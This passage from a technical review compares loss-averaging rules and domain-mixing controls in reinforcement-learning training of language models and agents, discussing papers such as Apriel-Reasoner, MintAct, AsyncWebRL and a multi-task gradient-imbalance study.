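Here $G$ is the gradient, $\Sigma$ contains the strengths, and $\eta$ is the size of the update. If a long episode contributes one pattern and a short episode contributes another at right angles to it, Muon applies both with equal strength, even if token-mean makes the long episode's pattern five times as strong. The averaging rule then has no effect. In practice, episodes share patterns, and Muon uses a running average of gradients from several updates, so some effect would remain, though it could be weaker than with an optimizer such as AdamW.

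### Math with a code tool

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* reports an advantage of about four points for a token-level loss. The experiments used two models, which were trained to solve problems with a code interpreter after supervised training on examples of tool use. Responses in the baseline setup were limited to 16,384 tokens.

The token-level recipe beat the sequence-level one by 3.95 points on AIME 2024 and 3.86 points on AIME 2025 when both were used to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the same amount of time. The two recipes performed about equally well on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The paper concludes that a token-level loss makes better use of a model that already explores well, because every token contributes equally to the update.

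The comparison can't support that conclusion on its own, because the recipes also use different importance ratios. The token-level recipe clips each token's ratio to between 0.80 and 1.28, while the sequence-level recipe clips the whole response's ratio to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. The much narrower range suits the sequence-level ratio, which stays close to 1, but it also changes which responses are excluded from an update.

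*ARLArena* tested this type of ratio separately by applying GSPO's sequence-level ratio and clipping while keeping token-mean. Scores on its two math benchmarks rose from 50.0% to 51.3% and from 30.8% to 38.0%. If the ratio also helped the sequence-level recipe in the other study, the averaging rule would have lowered that recipe's score by more than the four points it lost overall. However, a "sequence" in *ARLArena* is a single turn, and its models and clipping ranges differed, so this is only a hint.

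The size of the gap is also uncertain. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so four points correspond to a little more than one problem. The paper averages the score over 32 attempts per problem, which reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers but not the variation between training runs.

### A constant instead of the number of steps

In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter vision-language models, Instruct and Thinking, to complete tasks on real websites. At each step, the agent sees a screenshot, writes a response and performs an action such as clicking or typing. It can take up to 10, 20 or 30 steps, depending on the task's difficulty. The test set contains 1,167 tasks on websites that don't appear in training.

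Their standard loss divides each episode's total by its number of steps, $m_i$. The alternative divides by a constant $k$, which they set to 10. If the episode contains $n_i$ generated tokens, its loss weight is proportional to

$$\frac{n_i}{m_i} \quad\text{with the standard loss,}\qquad \frac{n_i}{k} \quad\text{with the constant}$$

Within a batch, dividing by a constant gives each episode the same share of the loss as token-mean does. The standard loss weights each episode by its average number of tokens per step, so it matches episode-mean only if that average is the same for every episode.

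Before training, failed episodes averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, partly because an episode that runs out of steps counts as a failure. Dividing by the number of steps therefore makes a token's coefficient about 2.4 times smaller in an average failure than in an average success. Bai and colleagues expected this weaker penalty to let failures grow longer, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* had argued for math answers.

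The choice of rule made almost no difference to test reward for either model, but with the constant, agents took fewer steps and wrote fewer tokens per step. The table compares the last 20 training steps of each run with the first 20, and gives two measures of how the Instruct model used its memory, a written record it updates at every step.

| | Division by steps | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-update time relative to the start, Instruct | 0.97 | 0.85 |
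| Gradient-update time relative to the start, Thinking | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Total time per training step relative to the start, Instruct | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Total time per training step relative to the start, Thinking | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Episodes whose first and last memory have the same headings | 7% | 65% |
| Memory headings that are generic, such as "task" | 34% | 11% |

Update time fell by 11–15% with the constant and by 3–5% without it. These figures compare each run with its own start, so that differences in hardware don't confuse the comparison. Judging by the total times, a training step became up to about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the 1.80-fold speedup that the paper claims in its conclusion.

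Judging by the memory figures, the extra length seems to have come from headings the agent added to its memory. When the loss was divided by the number of steps, the agent tended to add a new heading at every step, so longer episodes also had longer responses. When the loss was divided by the constant, the agent usually chose a few headings at the start and kept them. An instruction to compress the memory reduced the growth but didn't stop it. With the step limits doubled, the memory grew even more.

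One piece of Bai and colleagues' supporting evidence is weaker than they suggest. They also trained a model with RAFT++, which learns only from successful episodes and divides by the number of steps. Its memory grew too, though less, which they take as a sign that the division is the cause. But failures produce no gradient in RAFT++, so a weak penalty on long failures can't explain the growth. Among successes, the division gives tokens in short episodes larger coefficients, which should favor short episodes.

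The growth with RAFT++ was also uneven. In successful episodes, the agent added 0.64 headings per step, compared with 0.65 for the untrained model. In failed episodes, it added 0.44, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model. A RAFT++ run with the constant divisor would show whether the choice of divisor contributed to this. The direct comparison of the two GRPO losses is better evidence because it changes only the divisor.

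All of these results come from one seed per setting. Bai and colleagues defend this by citing the large test set and earlier work in which repeated runs ended with similar scores. The same pattern appeared in both models, so the shorter episodes are less likely to be due to chance.

The full system scored 45.4% on the test set, above the previous best of 42.9%. The versions with and without the constant had nearly the same test reward, so the averaging rule doesn't explain that gain.

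### Why the results conflict

The results are more consistent for length than for success. Dividing the loss by a constant instead of by episode length shortened web episodes, and Dr. GRPO, which makes a similar change, shortened incorrect math answers. Both results fit the argument that episode-mean averaging penalizes each token in a long failed episode too weakly.

Weak penalties on long failures don't always lower the success rate. Zhang and colleagues raised success on ALFWorld by giving episodes equal weight, even though failures there were much longer than successes. Their agents saw only the last two turns, so they had less chance to build up the kind of written record that grew in the web tasks. The web agents wrote more without succeeding less often. A link between length and failure may therefore affect how much agents write in one environment and how often they succeed in another.

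The strength of the starting model doesn't predict which rule works better. *Part I* found that episode-mean suited aligned models because they already reasoned well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* found that a token-level loss suited the model with the stronger starting performance. Both papers' explanations are sensible, but they were made after the fact and they conflict. Model size doesn't resolve the conflict, since the stronger model in the second comparison was smaller and from a newer generation.

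A wide spread of lengths could explain why row-mean did so badly on math in *ARLArena*, but it doesn't easily explain why the preferred rule changed between the 4B and 8B models on WebShop, where the limits on turns and tokens were the same. The larger model may have written turns of different lengths, or the difference may be noise.

Noise of that size is realistic, since the WebShop baseline of Zhang and colleagues scored 18 points lower in later runs than in the original one. In *ARLArena*, which gives only one figure per setting, the rules differ by less than that on every task outside math. The software runs by Ruan and colleagues also show that a new seed can reverse the ranking. Without repeated runs, a difference of five or ten points on an agent task is weak evidence for either rule.

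### Choices without a comparison

Some researchers chose a rule for their agent recipes without testing it separately. Fan and colleagues used episode-mean for *EviRover*, and Li and colleagues used token-mean for *CompactionRL*.

None of the experiments described here varies the averaging rule while training one model on both short math answers and long agent episodes. *ARLArena* covers both math and agent tasks but trains a separate model for each, so the averaging rule never affects their relative weight within a batch.

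*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* comes closer, with a training set of about 30,000 math, science and coding problems, but it uses the same code tool throughout and compares the recipes only on AIME. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also includes a joint run on math and code, but only after choosing prompt-mean.

These experiments mostly test how to weight long and short attempts at similar tasks. When a batch mixes math and agent tasks, the rule also changes how much each kind of task counts. To measure the effect on each skill, a developer would have to train on the same mixture under each rule, with several seeds, and test math and agent work separately.

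## What do published recipes for mixed environments do about episode length?

Published recipes show what developers chose and which quantities they tried to balance, but they can't establish which averaging rule works best on a mixture of short and long tasks. Pardinas and colleagues, who trained *Apriel-Reasoner*, and Gao and colleagues, who trained *MintAct*, describe their controls in detail. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* covers a 230-billion-parameter model built for agent work. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) covers a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan.

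| Recipe | Tasks that share a batch | Averaging rule in the formula | What the developer balances | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Apriel-Reasoner* | math, code, logic puzzles, instruction following, function calling | episode-mean | completed episodes | 16,000 generated tokens in every domain |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | agent environments from more than 20 domains | episode-mean | training samples, roughly | history summarized after 80,000 tokens |
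| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks | prompt-mean | proportions of the training data, stage by stage | up to 192,000 tokens, raised separately for each domain |
| *MintAct* | phone and desktop tasks | token sum divided by one number for all episodes | groups with mixed rewards | a maximum number of turns |

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of 4,000-token math answers and 60,000-token code repairs, in groups of equal size. The first three formulas give each kind of task half of the loss weight. The formula in *MintAct* would give the repairs 94%.

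Most of these recipes therefore keep long tasks from taking weight from short ones, though their developers don't seem to have chosen them for that reason. GSPO averages the loss over episodes, but Pardinas and colleagues use it because its importance ratio covers the whole episode, as the reward does. Meituan cites GSPO's stability on long agent episodes and its results on mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their weights for each token.

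The entry for MiniMax is less certain than the others. Its algorithm, CISPO, caps the importance ratio but keeps every token in the gradient. The printed formula, like *DAPO*'s, divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group, and in both cases it is unclear whether the code does the same. If MiniMax's code divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead, the repairs in the example would have 94% of the weight here too.

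MiniMax also treats each model response in an agent episode, together with the context before it, as a separate training sample. This doesn't change the loss weights under either reading of the formula, because both count tokens rather than samples.

### Training domains separately

A developer can avoid the question by keeping math and agent tasks in separate batches. According to Pardinas and colleagues, the developers of GLM and Nemotron-Cascade train on one domain after another, while those of OLMo 3 and Kimi K2 train on several together.

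When each domain has its own stage, the averaging rule no longer divides an update's weight between domains. Under token-mean, the weights in every update add up to 1, whether the update contains short answers or long episodes. A stage of 100 math updates and a stage of 100 agent updates have the same total weight, so a domain's share depends on how many updates the developer gives it and on the learning rate. With a fixed-constant sum, the agent stage would still have more weight because its episodes are longer.

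The main objection to separate stages is that later training can undo earlier gains. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives this as its reason for mixing all four domains in every stage. Early stages put more weight on reasoning and general tasks, and later ones raise the proportion of coding and agent tasks. The description of this schedule gives no ratios.

Meituan combines the two approaches. It trains a specialist model for each domain, then merges the specialists, partly through their weights and partly through their data. The batches with more than 20 domains consist of agent environments, so the balance between math and agent work in the finished model also depends on the merge, which no averaging rule controls.

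### How the consumed mix drifts from the planned one

When tasks do share a batch, the mixture the model trains on can differ from the one the developer planned. Modern systems generate episodes and update the model at the same time, so that the hardware doesn't sit idle while one slow episode finishes. If the trainer takes episodes as they finish, it gets the short ones first. In MiniMax's system, where an episode can take anywhere from seconds to hours, this approach filled early batches with short, easy tasks and left the hard ones for later. MiniMax blames that ordering for unstable training.

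Dropping groups in which every attempt gets the same reward shifts the mixture of domains again. Suppose phone workers finish 100 groups an hour, 50 of them with mixed rewards, and desktop workers finish 10, eight of them with mixed rewards. If the trainer used every group with mixed rewards, 86% of its groups would come from phones, even if the developer had planned an equal split.

How long the drift lasts depends on how the system starts new episodes. If one pool of workers draws every new prompt with the planned probabilities, and every episode eventually finishes, the mix of completed episodes approaches the planned mix without any correction, because only the episodes still running are missing from it. If each domain has its own workers, as in the phone and desktop example, the faster domain supplies more episodes throughout training. Dropped groups cause a lasting shift in both cases.

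### Limiting how far short tasks can run ahead

MiniMax's remedy is a window over the first $W$ positions in the task queue, with $W$ set to 30% of the queue's length. The trainer may take any finished episode inside the window, but none behind it. The window moves forward only when the trainer has consumed the task at its head.

In a queue of 1,000 tasks, half of them math, a greedy trainer could use all 500 math answers before the first slow repair finished. With a window of 300 positions, it could use about 150 before it had to wait for a repair. A smaller window would keep the batches closer to the original order but leave more hardware idle.

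The window affects when the trainer uses an episode, but not the total mixture over the whole queue. Under prompt-mean with a fixed number of prompts per batch, each prompt has the same weight whichever batch it lands in. Under token-mean the order would matter, because a math answer weighs more in a batch of short answers than in a batch full of long repairs.

### Adaptive sampling in *Apriel-Reasoner*

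Pardinas and colleagues correct the mixture earlier, when the system picks the next prompt. Let $w_d$ be the planned share of domain $d$, $n_d$ its number of completed episodes so far, and $N$ the total over all domains. The sampler works as follows:

1. Until 50 episodes are complete, it draws domains with their planned probabilities $w_d$.
2. After that, it divides each domain's planned share by its actual share, and keeps the result between 0.1 and 10. A domain with no completed episodes gets a factor of 10.
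3. It multiplies each planned share by this factor and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws a domain with the new probabilities, then picks a prompt from that domain at random.

In symbols,

$$\alpha_d = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{w_d}{n_d/N},\,0.1,\,10\right), \qquad p_d = \frac{w_d\,\alpha_d}{\sum_j w_j\,\alpha_j}$$

In the first logged window, which had too much function calling and too few logic puzzles, the correction factor was 0.49 for function calling and 2.63 for logic puzzles. If the other three domains were short of their targets by the same proportion, the sampler would next draw function calling 4% of the time and logic puzzles 33%.

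The completed mix later stayed very close to its targets, with an average deviation of 0.035 percentage points after 952,000 episodes. That figure is cumulative over the whole run, so a single update could have a very different mixture without it showing in the average. At that stage, 1,000 consecutive math episodes would raise math's cumulative share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the sampler. Pardinas and colleagues didn't run the same training with fixed probabilities, and part of the early drift might have disappeared anyway as slower episodes finished. The first window also doesn't reliably show training without the sampler, because the sampler could start correcting after the first 50 of the window's 2,928 episodes.

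Pardinas and colleagues chose the planned shares by trying several mixtures and keeping the one that did best on validation problems from the five domains. They used an episode-mean loss, so math's 40% share gives it about 40% of the loss weight, apart from the effects of dropped groups and clipping. A developer who copied the mixture but used a token-mean loss would train with different weights from the ones they tested.

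### Quotas in *MintAct*

*MintAct* applies its quotas when the trainer assembles a batch, so each domain fills 32 of the 64 places with groups that have mixed rewards. To avoid generating groups that the trainer would discard, workers count the full quotas each domain has supplied and pause if their own domain is at least one training batch ahead of the slowest. They resume when the slowest domain catches up.

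The pause saves a lot of computation. At the invented rates of 50 useful groups an hour for phones and 8 for desktops, the desktop domain needs four hours to supply 32 groups. Without the pause, phone workers would produce 200 useful groups in that time, and the trainer would discard 168 of them.

Lifting the quotas after a set time keeps training from stalling, but the batch departs from the planned mixture when one domain supplies too few useful groups. If the desktop workers had supplied only 10 useful groups when the time ran out, phone groups would fill the other 54 places and the batch would be 16% desktop. This is most likely when desktop tasks have become too easy or are still too hard. A reader would need to know how often the trainer lifted the quotas to work out what mixture the model actually trained on.

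### Extra groups for hard tasks

Meituan found that strictly balancing domains within each batch made the trainer wait for the slow ones. Meituan therefore gives slow domains a larger quota of attempts and samples fast domains less, which keeps the mixture roughly balanced but doesn't guarantee balance in any one batch.

The same system gives tasks with a low success rate more attempts by copying each one into several groups, and it computes advantages separately within each group. Under episode-mean, a task with three groups has three times the loss weight of a task with one, so a count of distinct prompts would understate the hard tasks' share of the loss.

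Separate groups keep the scheduling simple, but they waste more attempts than one large group would, because a group with no successes produces no gradient. For a task that the model solves 10% of the time, the chance of no success is 43% in a group of eight attempts and 8% in a group of 24. Splitting 24 attempts into three groups of eight would therefore waste 43% of them on average, instead of 8%.

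### Balancing tokens instead

All of these controls are based on counts of prompts, episodes or groups, and none fixes the number of generated tokens. They therefore suit the episode-mean loss of *Apriel-Reasoner* better than the token-sum loss of *MintAct*.

A developer who wanted each domain to have a set share $w_d$ of the tokens could choose the quotas from the mean episode lengths $\bar n_d$. With $B$ groups per batch,

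$$q_d = B\cdot\frac{w_d/\bar n_d}{\sum_j w_j/\bar n_j}$$

If desktop attempts contained twice as many generated tokens as phone attempts, splitting the tokens equally would require 43 phone groups and 21 desktop groups. Because the lengths change during training, the trainer would have to keep updating the quotas. Each update would also include fewer desktop outcomes, which could make the desktop part of the gradient noisier.

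### Normalizing advantages within each task

Domains can also differ in the size of their advantages. A test suite that gives 0 or 1 produces large differences between attempts, while a judge that scores most reports between 0.6 and 0.8 produces small ones. A developer can even this out by standardizing the advantages within each task or domain:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in domain $d$, computed over either episodes or tokens. This step gives advantages the same typical size in every domain, but it doesn't change $n_i$ or the loss coefficients, so long episodes weigh as much as before.

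In the earlier batch, which has equal numbers of 4,000-token math answers and 60,000-token repairs, the advantages might have a typical size of 0.5 in math and 0.1 in the repairs. Multiplying each domain's loss weight by its typical advantage size gives a rough measure of its contribution to the update.

| Math's share of weight times advantage | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
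| Token-mean | 25% | 6.25% |
| Episode-mean | 83% | 50% |

Under token-mean, normalization reduces math's weight. Math's larger rewards had partly made up for its short answers, and once the reward scales are equal, each domain's weight is exactly its share of the tokens. Under episode-mean, normalization gives the two domains equal weight. Normalization therefore complements the choice of averaging rule but can't replace it.

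With a token-mean loss, computing the mean over tokens would also balance reinforcement and suppression within each domain, as it did in the software runs by Ruan and colleagues. But a domain with long episodes would still have more weight than one with short episodes.

How much this normalization matters depends on the rest of the recipe. GRPO already divides by each group's standard deviation, which removes most differences in scale. *MintAct* doesn't divide by it, but its judge gives only 0 or 1. In a group of eight with mixed rewards, the standard deviation is then between 0.33 and 0.5, so normalization could change the balance between phone and desktop tasks by a factor of at most about 1.5. It would have a larger effect if test suites scored some tasks and judging models scored others. In that case it would also carry the same risk as dividing by the group's standard deviation, because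 it enlarges small score differences that may be noise.

### What the recipes do to discourage length

Three of the recipes also address length through the reward. Pardinas and colleagues penalize answers longer than 14,000 tokens, with a penalty that rises from 0 at that length to 1 at the 16,000-token limit. For a correct answer, the code multiplies the penalty by the fraction of the group's attempts that succeeded, which reduces it for hard problems.

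A correct answer of 15,000 tokens therefore loses 0.5 if all eight attempts succeeded and 0.06 if it was the only success. Wrong answers and answers cut off by the limit get the full penalty, so the penalty alone can produce a gradient in a group with no correct answer.

Pardinas and colleagues compared this penalty with one that ignored difficulty. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 78.3% with this penalty and 71.7% with the other, while the average answer was only slightly longer, at 11,300 tokens instead of 11,100. AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, but coding accuracy was also higher, at 70.8% compared with 67.7%. All five training domains have single-turn tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the same penalty would help an agent.

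MiniMax bases part of an agent's reward on how long it took compared with a reference time, so the agent can gain by running several tool calls in parallel, even if it writes just as many tokens. Training episodes can thus finish sooner without having less weight in a token count. Meituan instead relaxes penalties on long episodes so that the model can find strategies that need many steps.

### How far can a reader bound the grader shares?

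*Apriel-Reasoner* comes closest to giving the information readers need. Programs grade all five of its domains, so if we leave out the length penalty, their combined share is 100% however we count it. The shares of individual graders, such as the test suites used for code, are harder to work out.

The planned and completed episode shares are known almost exactly. To convert them into token shares, we would need the mean length of the training episodes in each domain, which Pardinas and colleagues don't give. But we can set limits by assuming that no domain's mean length is more than $r$ times another's. A domain's token share is smallest when its own episodes are the shortest and all others are $r$ times as long, and largest in the opposite case. With an episode share of $s$, its token share must lie between

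$$\frac{s}{s + r(1-s)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{rs}{rs + 1 - s}$$

The test results suggest a plausible value for $r$. The trained model averaged 11,300 tokens on AIME 2025, 7,400 on a coding benchmark and 1,900 on a benchmark of general knowledge, so the longest average was about six times the shortest. The training problems were different, and function calls may be shorter still, so the ratio in training could be larger.

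The same formula bounds the shares after the code drops groups without reward differences, with $r$ now the largest ratio between any two domains' fractions of surviving episodes. The table assumes a ratio of at most 3 for survival and at most 6 for length. It also shows each domain's share of the prompts in the training datasets.

| Domain | Prompts in the datasets | Completed episodes | Episodes after dropping groups | Generated tokens, before dropping groups |
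|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 49% | 40% | 18–67% | 10–80% |
| Code | 9% | 25% | 10–50% | 5–67% |
| Logic puzzles | 5% | 15% | 6–35% | 3–51% |
| Instruction following | 36% | 10% | 4–25% | 2–40% |
| Function calling | 2% | 10% | 4–25% | 2–40% |

Dataset sizes don't predict the training mix well. Instruction following supplies 36% of the prompts but 10% of the episodes. By the 683,000th episode, the sampler had returned to each of the roughly 4,000 function-calling prompts about twice but had gone through less than a third of the math problems.

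Because the loss averages over episodes, the column for episodes after dropping groups also gives the limits for the loss weight before clipping. The test suites could have had from 10% to 50% of that weight. The kinds of reward narrow this down a little. Instruction following earns partial credit for each constraint the model satisfies, so ties should be rarer there than in code, where an episode scores 1 only if every test passes. This makes instruction following's true share more likely to be above 10% than the table alone would suggest.

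To replace the ranges with estimates, we would need, for each of the five domains, the mean length of the training episodes and the fraction that survived the filter. If length and survival are related, as they would be if easy problems had short answers and were filtered out more often, we would also need the mean length of the surviving episodes to estimate the token shares after filtering.

For *MintAct*, which has a single judge, only the split between phone and desktop is unknown. The mean number of generated tokens in each domain would be enough to determine it, provided that the trainer rarely lifted the quotas.

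A similar calculation for MiniMax would need the mixing ratios, the number of updates in each stage, and confirmation that the code normalizes by prompt. For Meituan's model, it would need the number of groups from each domain after oversampling and how much each specialist contributed to the merged model.

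## Does a larger share of the loss mean a larger share of what is learned?

Even if Pardinas and colleagues had published enough to show that test suites carried exactly 25% of the loss weight, we couldn't conclude that a quarter of what the model learned came from test suites. The loss weight multiplies gradients that differ in size and direction.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) makes this separation explicit by splitting the policy gradient into two products, for single-turn and multi-turn episodes alike:

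$$\nabla_\theta J = m_S\,\bar\nabla_S - m_F\,\bar\nabla_F$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_F$ are the total weights on successes and failures, and $\bar\nabla_S$ and $\bar\nabla_F$ are the average log-probability gradients that those weights multiply. The averaging rule and the advantages determine the weights. The average gradients depend on how much the gradients of individual tokens cancel out.

### How an episode's gradient grows with its length

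Let $s_{i,t}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in episode $i$. Before clipping, the episode contributes $c_i A_i \sum_t s_{i,t}$ to the update. If $V$ is the mean squared size of one token's gradient and $r$ is the average correlation between the gradients of two tokens, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t\Big\|^2 = nV\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

If the token gradients are independent, $r$ is 0 and the sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{nV}$. If they all point the same way, $r$ is 1 and the size is $n\sqrt V$. Multiplying by each rule's coefficient gives the size of the episode's contribution, in units of $|A|\sqrt V$:

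| | Token-mean | Episode-mean |
|---|---|---|
| All token gradients point the same way | $n/T$ | $1/N$ |
| Token gradients are independent | $\sqrt n/T$ | $1/(N\sqrt n)$ |

Under token-mean, a 60,000-token code repair has 15 times the loss weight of a 4,000-token math answer with an advantage of the same size, but its gradient is only 3.9 times as large if the tokens are independent. Under episode-mean, the two have equal loss weight, but the repair's gradient is only 0.26 times as large on the same assumption. Even a correlation of $r = 0.001$ between tokens would raise these gradient ratios to 13.5 and 0.90.

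If the episodes in the invented run with four graders are independent, their squared gradients add up, so each grader's episodes account for a share of the total.

| Grader | Loss weight, token-mean | Squared gradient, token-mean | Loss weight, episode-mean | Squared gradient, episode-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 21% | 21% | 60% | 42% |
| Test suite | 52% | 52% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Judging model | 26% | 26% | 10% | 0.9% |
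| Reward model | 2% | 2% | 20% | 56% |

Under episode-mean, the 1,000-token chats would supply more than half of the squared gradient and the repairs almost none.

In theory, $r$ should be near zero when a model trains on its own output. At every position, the average of $s_t$ over the tokens the model might write is zero, whatever came before, so two positions are uncorrelated on average, though selecting episodes by their length or reward can reintroduce some correlation. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction by sampling 128 answers to one math question from a 7-billion-parameter model. The squared distance of an answer's gradient from the mean gradient grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. The same pattern held for other questions and in another layer.

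In supervised training, both *LESS* (2024) and *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found that longer examples tend to have smaller gradients if the loss averages over each example's tokens. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that gradient size fell roughly as one over the logarithm of the length, much more slowly than the predicted one over the square root. If that trend continued to 60,000 tokens, the repair's gradient would be 11 times the math answer's under token-mean and 0.75 times under episode-mean. But supervised text usually comes from a source other than the model being trained, so the argument for zero correlation doesn't apply to it.

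He and colleagues also tried coefficients proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, all episodes would have gradients of equal size if tokens were independent. Average accuracy over four settings was 66.2% with a fixed constant (equivalent to $\alpha = 0$), 68.0% with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 69.1% with $\alpha = 1$, which gives episodes that are normalized together the same relative weights as episode-mean. Equal gradient sizes therefore had no special advantage, although the differences are small. Their claim that the method is unbiased assumes that long and short episodes have the same expected gradient, which is doubtful when long ones fail more often.

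### More weight can mean more noise

The part of an episode's gradient that grows with the square root of its length is mostly noise. This noise differs between episodes and averages out, so the model learns from what remains.

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) separates an agent's turns into critical and routine ones. A turn is routine if the final reward has the same distribution whichever action the agent takes, as when it chooses between running the full test suite and running only the failing test. The reward contains no information about that choice, so the turn's expected contribution to the gradient is zero. But in any single episode, training makes the chosen action more or less likely according to the episode's advantage, which adds noise.

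Suppose two attempts each have five critical turns, but one lasts 10 turns and the other 50, and all turns are equally long. Token-mean gives the longer attempt five times the loss weight, although its 40 extra turns add only noise. Episode-mean gives the attempts equal weight, but each critical turn in the longer one has a fifth of the coefficient of a critical turn in the shorter one. Neither rule weights the loss in proportion to the amount of useful signal.

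Pernot and Retault compared this kind of training with a method that estimates a separate advantage for each turn. In theory, the second method's gain in signal-to-noise ratio grows as $1/\sqrt\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that are critical, so a tenfold fall in $\rho$ would increase the gain about 3.2 times. This law explained 99.9% of the variation in a simple simulated environment. However, the law assumes perfect estimates for each turn, and real turns are rarely exactly routine. A model that is nearly certain what to do on routine turns also produces little noise there.

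*CaPtain* (2026) describes an extreme case of noisy updates in training a robot agent over many turns. With only two starting situations per update, successive updates were almost at right angles to each other, and the distance from the initial weights grew with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. The paper estimated that thousands of episodes were needed to average out the noise and increased its batch to 1,024 episodes. The model learned little from the smaller batches, even though their loss weights added up as usual.

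### Advantages, clipping and the optimizer

An episode's gradient also depends on the size of its advantage. *PAC* (2026) uses a task's average absolute advantage to estimate how much the task can still change the model, assuming that the size of log-probability gradients varies smoothly between tasks. *GoLongRL* (2026) warns that tasks with continuous scores can dominate those with pass-or-fail rewards, because a task's gradient depends on the variance of its rewards. This doesn't always happen, because pass-or-fail rewards have the highest variance of any rewards between 0 and 1 with the same mean. However, the pass-or-fail rewards in a group are also more likely to be all equal, in which case their variance is zero.

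Clipping removes some terms after the first update on a batch, and the optimizer then rescales the remaining gradient. AdamW rescales it separately for each model weight, so if the math and code-repair tasks affected entirely separate weights, both would get full-sized steps regardless of how the averaging rule divided the loss between them. Where they affect the same weights, the task with the larger gradient has more influence on the direction of the step.

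### Equal sampling, unequal gradients

In the Meta study *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) tested whether tasks have equally large gradients when each is equally likely to supply a prompt. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. One mixture of tasks combined programming, a number puzzle called Countdown, competition math and questions about financial tables. The other had three math tasks, ranging from basic arithmetic to hard problems.

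Measuring a gradient's size is harder than it sounds, because noise makes the squared size of a batch gradient too large on average. Wu and colleagues split each batch into halves and took the inner product of the two gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat g_1 \cdot \hat g_2\bigr] = \|g\|^2$$

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average and leaves the expected gradient. To save computation, only the last attention block was measured, after a check in one model showed that earlier blocks gave a similar ranking.

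In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for competition math, so the gradient itself was up to 3.9 times as large. In the math mixture, the squared gradient for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks, so the gradient was up to 5.7 times as large.

These differences didn't match how much the model was learning on each task. Wu and colleagues measured a task's learning gain as its average training reward over a number of steps after a given point, minus the average over the same number of steps before it. Programming had one of the lowest gains despite its large gradient, and arithmetic had the lowest gain in the second half of training. As an explanation, they suggest that the squared gradient within one task should shrink as the model approaches its best performance, but that the factor relating the squared gradient to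 the remaining gap in performance depends on the task.

Average absolute advantages didn't explain the imbalance either. They tracked gradient size within a task, but gradient sizes differed greatly between tasks at the same advantage. This contradicts the assumption in *PAC* and means normalizing advantages within each task wouldn't make the gradients equal in size.

Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, while giving every task at least a 10% chance of being sampled. If the model had the most to learn from the tasks with large gradients, average test accuracy should have risen.

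| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, by gradient | Three math tasks, equal sampling | Three math tasks, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, but most of the differences are small enough to be noise. Another Llama run with almost equal sampling weights reached 43.7% accuracy, about three points below the run with exactly equal weights. The test therefore shows no benefit from sampling according to gradient size, but it is only weak evidence of harm. The mismatch between gradients and learning gains is better evidence for the paper's main claim.

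### Does averaging over tokens remove the effect of length?

Wu and colleagues say that episode length should not, in principle, affect the size of the gradient, because the policy loss averages over tokens. That would be true only if each additional token added as much signal as the average earlier token, and in the same direction. If the additional tokens are routine and add little signal, the average gradient shrinks as the episode grows.

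The claim also depends on which average the code computes. Wu and colleagues built their system on verl but don't name the aggregation option. verl's default is token-mean, which gives longer episodes more weight, as both *ARLArena* and Lambert point out. Episode-mean would remove this difference from training. Dividing each task's gradient by that task's token count when measuring it would remove the difference only from the measurement.

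Gradient size did not track prompt length in the study. Arithmetic had the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens on average, and the largest gradients in its mixture, while the financial questions had long prompts and large gradients. But prompt tokens don't enter the loss. Response tokens do, and response length showed no clear relation to gradient size either, but all responses were single-turn and limited to 4,096 tokens. The study shows that differences between tasks can outweigh differences in length among short answers, but it can't settle whether a 60,000-token agent episode would behave the same way.

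### Training on one task changes another

A task's performance also depends on updates from other tasks. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the combined gradient, the expected reward on task $i$ changes by about

$$\Delta J_i \approx \eta \sum_j g_i \cdot g_j$$

where $g_j$ is task $j$'s contribution to the gradient, including its loss weight. A positive inner product means that training on task $j$ also helps task $i$, and a negative one means that it does harm.

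*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that training on one kind of task mostly helped with the others. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on examples, then ran reinforcement learning on math, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks, both separately and together. Training on instruction following alone, with no math grader, raised the score on the AIME 2024 math test from 56.0% to 67.8%. That increase was more than half of the gain from math training.

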